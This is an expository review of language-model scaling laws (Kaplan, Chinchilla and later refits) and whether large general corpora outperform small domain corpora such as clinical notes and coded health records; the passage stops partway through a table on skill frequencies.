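# Data scaling laws and the advantage of large general training corpora in low-data domains

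## Pretraining, clinical text and the argument from scale

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's error from the model's size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computation used to train it. Researchers derive them by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Error falls predictably as all three increase, so developers have trained their models on ever larger general corpora, which are collections of text from the web, books and code not selected for any one field.

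A common argument is that in low-data domains, where little text is available, a model trained on a vast general corpus should do better than one trained mainly on the field's own small collection. The main test of this argument is clinical notes, which doctors and nurses write while caring for patients. The same question arises in finance and in languages with few speakers.

### How a model learns from text

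Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. A program splits the training text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, and repeats this at each position in the corpus.

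Pretraining on text needs no manual labels, because the correct answers are already in the text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) calls this self-supervised learning and describes a variant in which the model predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Several of the older clinical models learned this way.

Loss measures how badly the predictions go. For each token in a text held back from training, take the probability that the model gave to that token and compute the negative of its natural logarithm. The average over all *T* tokens is the loss:

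L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats, and a token to which it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of e² ≈ 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Some clinical studies report perplexity instead of loss.

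A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so the same model can have a low loss on encyclopaedia articles and a high one on radiology reports. The loss also depends on how the program splits text into tokens. Because of this dependence on tokenization, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warn in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning.

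The open model Olmo 3 gives an idea of current proportions. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers assembled 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material for pretraining. They then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected text and practice tasks, and finally on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these three stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model.

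Suppose a hospital wants such a model to find the follow-up appointments mentioned in its discharge summaries. It has three ways to adapt the model:

- Continued pretraining repeats the next-token exercise on the hospital's own archive. It needs a great many notes but no labels. Researchers also call it domain-adaptive pretraining.
- Fine-tuning, in this setting, needs labels. Clinicians mark the relevant sentences in a set of summaries, and further training adjusts the weights until the model's output matches the marks.
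- Prompting leaves the weights alone. A user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and puts the summary after it.

The hospital can also combine them, for instance by continuing pretraining on its archive and then fine-tuning the result.

### What clinical notes look like

Here is an invented admission note:

> 72F, h/o HFrEF, AF on apixaban, c/o SOB x3d, worse lying flat. No CP. Crackles both bases, 2+ leg edema. CXR: congestion. Imp: ADHF. IV furosemide, strict I/O, BMP in AM.

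A journal report of the same case might begin, "A 72-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, for which she took the anticoagulant apixaban, presented with three days of breathlessness." A colleague on the ward would understand the note at a glance, although it contains no complete sentences or definitions of its abbreviations. "CP" means chest pain here, but in a children's clinic it could mean cerebral palsy. "Imp" introduces the diagnosis (acute decompensated heart failure), and everything after that is the plan, though it has no heading.

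Notes of this kind are clinical text. Journal articles, abstracts and textbooks are biomedical text, which covers the same subject in a very different style. Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, contrast the grammatical errors and undefined abbreviations in hospital records with biomedical prose polished by authors and editors. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, attribute the shorthand in clinical notes to lack of time.

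Medical licensing exams are written in fluent prose, so a good score shows that a model has medical knowledge, but not whether it can read a ward note. Jia and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 recent studies of language models in medicine, which found that only 5% evaluated models on real patient-care data.

### Why clinical text is scarce

Hospitals produce enormous numbers of notes, but researchers lack access to them, and privacy law is the first obstacle. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information, so anyone who wants to share notes widely must first remove names, dates and other identifying details. The best-known public collection, MIMIC, comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. PhysioNet, the archive that distributes MIMIC, lists 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355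 radiology reports in its current notes module. According to the MIMIC documentation, the curators replaced each identifying detail with three underscores. The notes therefore differ slightly from those on a working ward.

Even after the details are removed, researchers must complete training and sign a data-use agreement before they can download MIMIC, and the agreement limits where they may send the notes. Lehman and colleagues report that in 2022 OpenAI kept whatever users submitted to its models as training data. Sending MIMIC notes to GPT-3 would therefore have broken the agreement, so one research team could test the model only on a restricted set of tasks.

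Models trained on clinical notes are also shared cautiously, because a model may reproduce passages of its training text. Lehman and colleagues released their models under the same kind of credentialed licence as the notes. They also reported that a University of Florida group had trained models with billions of parameters on its own hospital's notes but had not released them at that time, probably because of the same risk.

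Each hospital system also keeps its own archive. NYU Langone Health in New York has one of the larger research collections. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 180 million of its notes, covering 11.7 million patients between 2003 and 2023, and states that the data cannot be made public. Outsiders cannot pool such an archive with others or check results against it.

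Clinical notes are also available commercially. The data company HealthVerity advertises a de-identified dataset built from more than 2.5 billion notes. If those notes average about 330 words, as the NYU notes do, the dataset would contain roughly a trillion tokens. This is a rough estimate based on a vendor's count, but it suggests that the shortage could ease for buyers with enough money.

General corpora are much larger. C4, a set of filtered web pages that many researchers used around 2020, has about 150 billion tokens. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), from a European academic consortium, presents a corpus of some 30 trillion tokens, close to half of them in languages other than English. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two 2026 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

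| Corpus | Content | Tokens | Multiple of MIMIC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | Notes from one Boston hospital | 2 billion | 1 | Lehman and colleagues |
| NYU Langone | Notes from one New York health system | 80 billion | 40 | Jiang and colleagues |
| C4 | Filtered web pages | 150 billion | 75 | Jia and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 Mix | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.9 trillion | 2,950 | *Olmo 3* |
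| HPLT 3.0 | Web text in close to 200 language and script combinations | 30 trillion | 15,000 | *HPLT 3.0* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Pretraining text of a commercial developer's model | 33 trillion | 16,500 | *DeepSeek-V4* |

These token counts are comparable only by order of magnitude, because they come from different tokenizers. The MIMIC figure works out to about 1.7 tokens per word and the NYU figure to about 1.3. DeepSeek's figure counts the tokens its model processed in training, which may include repeats. The gap between clinical and general corpora may also be growing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that language training sets grow 3.7-fold a year, whereas a hospital's archive grows only as fast as its staff write.

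### The argument in four premises

The case for the general model rests on four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Loss falls predictably as the amount of training text grows.** Fitted laws are the direct evidence. Kaplan and colleagues trained on sets ranging from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that loss fell along a smooth curve, provided that the model grew too. DeepSeek's corpus is more than a thousand times larger than the top of that range. The premise therefore depends on later fits as well, and on theories that explain why the curve should continue.

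2. **What a model learns from general text carries over to the field.** Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books and Wikipedia. Loss there fell in step with loss on the web text used for training, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. Defenders of general models can point to the parallel fall, and defenders of specialised ones to the gap that remained. None of the test texts resembled a hospital note. Transfer experiments can show how far the finding extends, and so can counts of how often clinical language turns up in general corpora.

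3. **The field's own text is too scarce for a specialised model to catch up.** Corpus sizes are only half of the evidence here. A token from a hospital note presumably teaches a model more about hospital notes than a token from a web page does, and the premise turns on how much more. On a simple count, the NYU archive would match DeepSeek's corpus if each clinical token were worth about 400 general ones, while MIMIC would need a rate of 16,500. Experiments can estimate the real rate by measuring how much domain text general pretraining replaces. Others test whether a developer can stretch a small corpus by repeating it.

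4. **Lower loss means better work on real tasks.** Comparisons of models on clinical tasks bear on this, and they already give some reason for care. When Jiang and colleagues followed their own models through pretraining, scores on reading-comprehension questions rose with more text, but prompted predictions of outcomes such as readmission to hospital stayed near chance. After fine-tuning, however, models with lower perplexity on the clinical tasks did tend to perform better. Loss, then, may say more about how well a model will learn a task than about whether it can already do it.

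If all four claims hold, a general model should beat a model trained only on the field's text. The argument gives much less reason to expect it to beat a model trained on both general text and the field's text, and studies of clinical models do not always distinguish these cases.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The four premises concern how a model trained on general text compares with one trained only on clinical text. Ideally, the two models would share a design and differ only in their pretraining text. Lehman and colleagues came close to this when they took T5, whose published versions were trained on general web text, and trained new versions from scratch on MIMIC. But the smaller published T5 had processed about 34 billion tokens of general text, while its clinical counterpart had processed about 40 billion by repeating the same 2 billion many times. Comparing the two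 therefore tests the effect of the kind of text far more than the advantage of a corpus thousands of times larger.

**General against general plus clinical training.** Here the specialised model is trained on general text and, either afterwards or at the same time, on a large quantity of clinical notes. When it starts from the same general model it is compared with, that model has no advantage in scale, and the comparison tests whether the notes add anything. A poor result may also reflect how the developers ran the extra training. Lehman and colleagues suspected that a badly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, had held back the version of T5 that they trained further on notes. The main NYU models also belong in this group. Their developers trained them from scratch, but mixed the 80 billion clinical tokens with 627 billion tokens from the web and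 other general sources.

Comparisons between a large prompted model and a small fine-tuned one produce the most striking size ratios. Lehman and colleagues compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with clinical models of 345 million. But the models also differ in their pretraining text and in whether they had labelled examples to learn from. If the small model wins, the labels may be the reason, and only a comparison with a general model fine-tuned on the same labels can show whether the clinical pretraining mattered. Hospitals do have to choose between these two kinds of model, though, because companies typically offer models of GPT-3's size only through an online interface, and many hospitals lack the hardware to run a comparable model themselves.

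## Fitted laws relating loss to model size and training text

The direct evidence for the first premise comes from fitted laws. A team trains dozens or hundreds of models that differ in size and in the amount of text they process, then measures each model's loss on held-out text. The team chooses a formula with a few unknown constants and uses a program to search for the values that best fit the measured losses. A demanding check is to predict the loss of a model larger than any in the set, then train that model and compare its loss with the prediction.

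Most of these formulas are power laws. Under a simple power law, every tenfold increase in text reduces the loss by the same fraction, whether the corpus grows from ten million tokens to a hundred million or from a billion to ten billion. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extrapolate beyond the last measurement.

### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents linked from Reddit posts that users had rated well. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. This count leaves out the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, because the curves came out cleaner without them. With *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of tokens in the corpus, the two basic laws are:

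L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

The first law applies when text is plentiful and performance is limited only by model size, and the second applies when the model is large and performance is limited only by the amount of training text. The team fitted the second law to runs of a single model design with about 700 million parameters, trained on portions of WebText2 of different sizes. They ended each run when the test loss stopped falling.

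A tenfold increase in text multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, which lowers it by about 20%. According to the formula, a corpus of 230 million tokens gives a loss of 3.24 nats, one of 2.3 billion gives 2.60, and one of 23 billion gives 2.09. The second tenfold increase lowers perplexity from about 13.5 to 8.1. It lowers the loss by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.64 for the first, even though it adds ten times as much new text.

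A third formula covers both limits at once, with slightly different constants because the team fitted them together:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

A small model gains little from a larger corpus once its size has become the main limit on its loss. For a model of 100 million parameters, going from 2.3 billion to 23 billion tokens lowers the loss by only 3%.

The opposite problem is overfitting, in which a model that is large for its corpus memorises passages instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much text a developer needs to keep the damage within the random variation between runs:

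D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

Under the fitted rule, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text, and a model of a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens. The 2 billion tokens of MIMIC would then support a model of roughly 37 million parameters, and the 80 billion tokens of the NYU archive would support one of roughly 5 billion. Both figures are rough because the rule comes from web text. The team also did not tune the techniques that curb overfitting, so better training could support larger models.

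The combined formula also fitted badly at the smallest corpus, about 22 million tokens, where one pass through the text took only 40 weight updates. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied small corpora thoroughly, which is a serious gap for anyone applying the laws to a field with very little text.

At the other end, the laws predict that loss keeps falling toward zero. No model can reach zero, because natural language is partly unpredictable and a writer can often choose among several reasonable words. Extended to DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the data law gives a loss of 1.05 nats, which is almost certainly too low. The team expected the laws to break down well before that point. They calculated that their laws for text and for computation would contradict each other at around a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats, though they thought the token figure could be off by a factor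 of ten either way.

### Loss on other kinds of text

For low-data domains, the most important finding in the 2020 work is the roughly constant offset between loss on the training text and loss on other text. In symbols, a general model's loss on a field it has not trained on would be

L(field) ≈ L(web) + k

where *k* is the offset. If *k* stays fixed, a developer can improve a model's predictions of clinical notes by adding web pages, without obtaining a single note. A model trained only on notes pays no offset, but its small corpus leaves it with a higher loss to begin with. The general model wins as long as the extra web text saves more than *k*. But as L(web) approaches its floor, further web text saves almost nothing, and *k* remains as the transfer gap.

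Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of models trained on WebText2 on two collections of books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a general archive of web pages. Loss on each fell with model size along a power law with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2. The gap between the loss on each dataset and the loss on WebText2 did not depend on how many layers the model had or on whether its training had finished.

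That is encouraging, but all four are public prose, and Common Crawl is close to the training text itself. The experiment does not show how large *k* would be for clinical notes, or whether it would stay constant. The evidence for a constant offset is also limited. The paper's summary describes the offset as roughly constant, but a figure caption describes it as growing very slowly, and slow growth could add up over a thousandfold increase in scale. The team compared models of different sizes and followed one large model through training, but did not compare general corpora of different sizes, which is the comparison the argument from scale needs most.

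### Why Chinchilla reversed the advice

Training takes approximately 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed computing budget therefore has to train a larger model on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computation should go into model size. With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.5 times as large and the text only 1.8 times as long. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on only about 300 billion tokens each.

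Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated how best to divide a computing budget between model size and training text in three ways: by tracing the lowest loss any run reached for each amount of computation, by finding the best model size at nine fixed budgets, and by fitting a formula to all the final losses. All three methods indicated that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They got the same result when they repeated the fixed-budget analysis on C4 and on computer code.

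Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also had lower loss on every part of the Pile, a collection that includes books, court opinions and scientific papers, and covers a wider range of text than the 2020 study did. However, Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the test passages.

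The two studies gave different estimates of the exponent *a* in the rule that the best model size grows as computation to the power *a*. The 2020 estimate was 0.73, and the Chinchilla estimate was about 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. The earlier team had used one schedule length for all runs, which made short runs look worse than necessary and so made extra text look less useful. They also noted that many of the earlier models were very small.

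Later work confirmed the part about small models but not the part about schedules. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to the uncounted embeddings. Embeddings make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but a very small share in a very large model. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster with computation than it does. To check this, they generated artificial results from the Chinchilla formula for models in the 2020 size range and left embeddings out of the parameter count, as in the 2020 work. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. When they trained five tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

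Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced the 2020 law on two web corpora and then changed the methods that had produced it. They counted the computation in the model's last layer, corrected the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, and tuned the optimiser separately for different model sizes. Their results then agreed closely with Chinchilla's, and they found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential. The two explanations overlap, since the last layer, like the embeddings, grows with the size of the vocabulary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a further re-analysis, also supports the Chinchilla advice.

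The correction matters for the argument from scale because it makes the amount of training text as important as model size. Under the Chinchilla advice, a model of GPT-3's size needs 3.7 trillion tokens, whereas a few hundred billion were enough for the largest models of the day under the 2020 advice.

### The Chinchilla formula and its refit

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three parts:

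L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited text, a minimum that the 2020 laws don't include. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text.

The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's size and computation from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. Their fit to these points differed clearly from the original:

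| Constant | Original value | Refitted value | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original paper made two mistakes. It rounded β to 0.28, which is enough to distort predictions at hundreds of billions of tokens. Its fitting program also stopped too early, because the team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements look negligible. A lead author confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper reported such narrow margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

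The refit strengthened the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants implied about 70 for a model like Chinchilla, which contradicted the team's other two methods and the 20 they actually used. The refitted constants imply about 20.

Even so, the individual numbers are not very reliable. The standard error of *B* is more than half its value. The usual fitting procedure also starts from thousands of combinations of constants and keeps the best result, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that these starting points are chosen entirely by heuristic.

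Besiroglu and colleagues also left five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their refit. Some models in that range had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar computation, and they could not explain why. The Chinchilla formula seemed to fail only at these points, so like the 2020 law, it worked worst where text was scarcest.

### What the formula implies for a small corpus

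The third term, B / D^β, gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of text costs. Suppose that clinical notes followed the same formula as Chinchilla's training text, with the same constants, and that each model was large enough for its size not to matter. The loss due to limited text would then be:

| Corpus | Tokens | Loss due to limited text, original constants | Loss due to limited text, refitted constants |
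|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 2 billion | 0.92 nats | 0.83 nats |
| NYU Langone | 80 billion | 0.32 nats | 0.21 nats |
| C4 | 150 billion | 0.27 nats | 0.17 nats |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion | 0.09 nats | 0.04 nats |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 0.06 nats | 0.02 nats |

With the refitted constants, a model trained on DeepSeek's corpus would have an advantage of about 0.80 nats over one trained only on MIMIC. The MIMIC model would predict notes better only if the offset *k* were larger than that. The advantage over a model trained on the NYU archive would be only about 0.19 nats, even though DeepSeek's corpus is 400 times larger than the archive, so a fairly modest offset would cancel it.

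This is a thought experiment. Notes may be more or less predictable than web text, the corpora use different tokenizers, and the formula is least reliable at the low end of the table. But under any reasonable change in the constants, multiplying an already large corpus still reduces loss much less than multiplying a small one by the same factor. The argument from scale is therefore much stronger against a specialised model trained on 2 billion tokens than against one trained on 80 billion, where the outcome depends almost entirely on *k*.

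### Training practice in 2025 and 2026

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation, but it does not include the cost of using the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users may prefer to train one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this as optimising for inference, the stage at which people use the finished model, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as deliberately overtrained.

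Departures from the rule can be large. Epoch AI lists 96 tokens per parameter for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and 26 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, both from June 2024. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would train on about 180 tokens per parameter in one pass through its 5.9-trillion-token corpus.

A field with little text cannot follow this practice using only its own data. At 20 tokens per parameter, MIMIC has enough text to train a model with 100 million parameters, and the NYU archive has enough for one with 4 billion. At 180 tokens per parameter, these limits fall to about 11 million and 440 million. Developers can train larger models by repeating the text, but the formula does not cover repetition because the Chinchilla runs all stopped before finishing one pass through their corpus.

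Overtrained models also fall outside the conditions under which many laws were fitted. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports tests in which formulas were fitted to runs with a single ratio of text to model size, then used to predict loss in runs with other ratios. The Chinchilla formula explained on average 78% of the variation in loss, and the 2020 formula 50%. Anyone who applies a published law to a small clinical corpus or a heavily overtrained general model should therefore check which ratios the original runs covered.

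### Scaling on medical records

Two studies fitted similar laws to health records. They used coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and admissions, in chronological order, and did not use written notes. A program turns each event into one or more tokens, adds tokens for the time between events, and sorts numerical results into ranges. The model then learns to predict the next token in a patient's history.

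Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, built such histories from MIMIC-IV and trained models of about 1 million to 982 million parameters on 267 million tokens. Each fixed computing budget had a clear best model size, as in the Chinchilla study. The best model size grew as computation to the power 0.58 and the best amount of data grew as computation to the power 0.44, but these exponents are uncertain because the dataset is so small.

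To predict readmission within 30 days, the team had each model continue a patient's history 20 times from the moment of discharge and counted how often a new admission appeared. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who was not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC rose from 0.679 with 1 million parameters to 0.740 with 9 million and 0.742 with 28 million, then stayed about the same in models several times larger.

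Zhang and colleagues attributed the plateau to a lack of data. Under their law, models above 28 million parameters would need more than 10 billion tokens, at least 37 times what MIMIC-IV provided. The larger models overfitted, and their losses were close to that of the 9-million-parameter model.

A much larger study, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. It used records from Cosmos, a database run by the medical software company Epic with data from 310 American health systems. The dataset covered 118 million patients and 151 billion tokens, more than 500 times as many as the MIMIC-IV study had. After a series of smaller runs, the researchers trained three models, called Comet, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. Performance kept improving up to the largest model, well past the size at which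 the MIMIC-IV models had levelled off. The largest model reached an AUC of 0.770 for predicting readmission, against 0.717 for the best model built specifically for that task, but purpose-built models did better on some other tasks, such as predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol.

The Comet exponents were 0.520 for model size and 0.512 for data, very close to Chinchilla's, but the best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, roughly 50 times that for ordinary text. There is no particular reason to assume that clinical notes behave the same way, since a list of codes has neither grammar nor the shorthand that makes notes hard to read. If they did, the shortage of clinical data would be far worse than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests.

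Both studies also found that models with lower loss made better predictions, which supports the fourth premise in this setting. However, the NYU models' prompted predictions of readmission stayed near chance. The form of the data may explain the difference. In a coded history, a new admission is one of the tokens the model learns to predict, so better next-token prediction directly improves the forecast. A model trained on prose has to connect a question about readmission with what it has learned from the notes.

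These studies are also of limited use for comparing general and specialised models because both teams started from random weights. Zhang and colleagues left the use of a pretrained language model for future work. The results show that a medical model needs a lot of data when it learns from medical data alone, but not how much of that data general text could replace.

### How far a fitted law can reach

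A fitted law is good evidence of a regular pattern within the range of the runs used to fit it. The Chinchilla result, in particular, has held up under several independent checks. Errors grow outside the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026), which compares formulas on a large public set of training runs, reports that the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large on runs far beyond the range as on runs within it. A new formula that combines features of the 2020 and Chinchilla laws cut the error by more than half when only model size or only the amount of training text was outside the range, but with the same data it did hardly better than the Chinchilla formula on the most distant runs.

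A good fit does not explain why the pattern exists. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. They also left open whether steady improvements in loss would improve performance on useful tasks. A small change in average loss can hide a large change in one ability, because the average covers every token. In a discharge summary, for example, most tokens have nothing to do with a missed follow-up appointment.

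For low-data domains, the most important point is that the constants apply only to the kind of text used to fit them, so even a law that fits web pages well does not give the value of *k* for hospital notes. Estimating that value requires measuring loss on hospital notes for general models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text.

### How much public text remains

General corpora cannot grow indefinitely. The most recent estimate of the stock of usable public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). The figure accounts for differences in quality and for developers using the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if overtraining became extreme.

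DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If training sets keep growing 3.7-fold a year, they would reach that size in less than two years. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, that final ninefold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Larger models could still bring some improvement, but Villalobos and colleagues expect those gains to level off too if the amount of text stays fixed.

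They mention synthetic text, other kinds of data and more efficient training as possible ways forward. They doubt that developers will make large-scale use of private text, such as personal messages, because of legal obstacles and because it is split among competing companies' platforms. The 300 trillion tokens do not include hospital notes, which face similar obstacles.

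## Theories of why loss follows power laws and why learning transfers

Several theories try to explain why loss falls as a power of the amount of training text. They also suggest what a general corpus can teach a model about a specialized field, and what determines the offset *k*, the extra loss a general model has on the field's text. In clinical medicine, for example, most of a hospital note relies on grammar, facts and reasoning that general text also contains, but some relies on shorthand that is rare outside hospitals.

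### Approximating a function on a data surface

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts with a model that approximates a smooth function of *d* variables by dividing the input space into small cubes and fitting a linear function inside each one.

1. If the cubes have sides of length *s*, filling a space of volume 1 takes N = 1/s^d of them. Each cube needs its own adjustable numbers, so *N* also stands for the size of the model.
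2. The error of a linear fit inside a cube is proportional to s².
3. The squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴. For a model that predicts probabilities, the loss above its minimum shrinks at the same rate.
4. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss above the minimum is proportional to N^(−4/d).

If a network approximates a function by dividing a d-dimensional space into small cubes, halving the side of the cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters. A passage of text has so many variables that adding parameters would barely reduce the loss if they all mattered. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a trained network maps its input onto a surface with far fewer dimensions, which keeps only the features needed to predict the next token. The dimension of that surface, usually called the data manifold, then determines the exponent of the power law.

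*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the amount of data. A large model that fits all its training examples still has to interpolate between them. With *D* examples scattered over the surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the error shrinks with it.

The theory's predictions were accurate when the researchers could set the dimension, d, themselves. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs, and the exponents were close to 4/d. The predictions fit language models less well. The 2020 exponent for model size, 0.076, implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a small GPT-2 model. The theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, but that means it doesn't explain the actual value.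 Their method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20. The implied dimension also depends heavily on the formula used to fit the loss. The refitted Chinchilla law, which includes a minimum loss as the theory requires, has an exponent of 0.348 for model size, which implies only 11 or 12 dimensions.

How much a low-data domain gains from general text depends largely on how much of that text lies near the domain's own text on the surface. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that fine-tuning may zoom in on a small region of a surface that pretraining has already mapped. Suppose that one token in a thousand of a 2-trillion-token general corpus came from text close to hospital notes. The corpus would then contain 2 billion nearby tokens, as many as MIMIC, and the more distant text would help further. Matching the NYU archive would take one token in 25. But where notes use conventions that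 web pages almost never contain, the corpus has almost no nearby examples, and adding more web pages of the same kind would not help.

Bahri and colleagues also found that the exponent depends much more on the inputs than on the task. When they merged the 100 categories of an image collection into fewer, broader ones, the exponent stayed the same. When they added noise to the images, it changed markedly. This suggests that networks mostly learn the structure of their inputs, which would help explain why one pretrained model can serve many tasks. It gives less reason to expect transfer to hospital notes, because they differ from the pretraining data in the inputs themselves.

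### Learning separate skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive power laws from how often skills are used rather than from geometry. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact, and that a model has either learned each skill or not. Models learn the most frequently used skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, with the *r*th most used skill needed at a frequency proportional to 1/r^(1+z), where *z* is a positive constant.

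A model that has learned the first *n* skills still does badly on every token that needs one of the others. Its loss above the minimum is proportional to the total frequency of the missing skills, which is proportional to 1/n^z. Michaud and colleagues relate this to the amount of text by assuming that a model needs at least τ examples to learn each skill. The rarest skill that appears at least τ times in a corpus of *D* tokens has a rank proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(1+z)), so the loss above the minimum is proportional to D^(−z/(1+z)).

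Under this theory, a smooth loss curve is the average of many sudden improvements. Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen with an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Their networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law.

The evidence from real language is weaker. In the Pythia models, which were trained on the same text at different sizes, loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, but concede that learning may be gradual. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicts 1.08, which is within the measurement's uncertainty of at least 0.2.

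The theory also implies that the exponent for data should be smaller than the exponent for model size. In the 2020 laws it is larger, at 0.095, where the theory would give 0.071. In the refitted Chinchilla law it is 0.366, where the theory would give 0.258. The theory's account of how skills depend on the amount of text is therefore probably too simple.

Even so, it gives a useful way to think about shorthand. Suppose that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn either of two things, with these invented frequencies:

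| Skill | Frequency in notes | Frequency in general text | Examples in MIMIC (2 billion tokens) | Examples in 2 trillion general tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a ward abbreviation | 1 in 20,000 tokens | 1 in 10 billion tokens | 100,000 | 200 |
| Recalling a fact about a rare disease | 1 in 10 million tokens | 1 in 100 million tokens | 200 | 20,000 |

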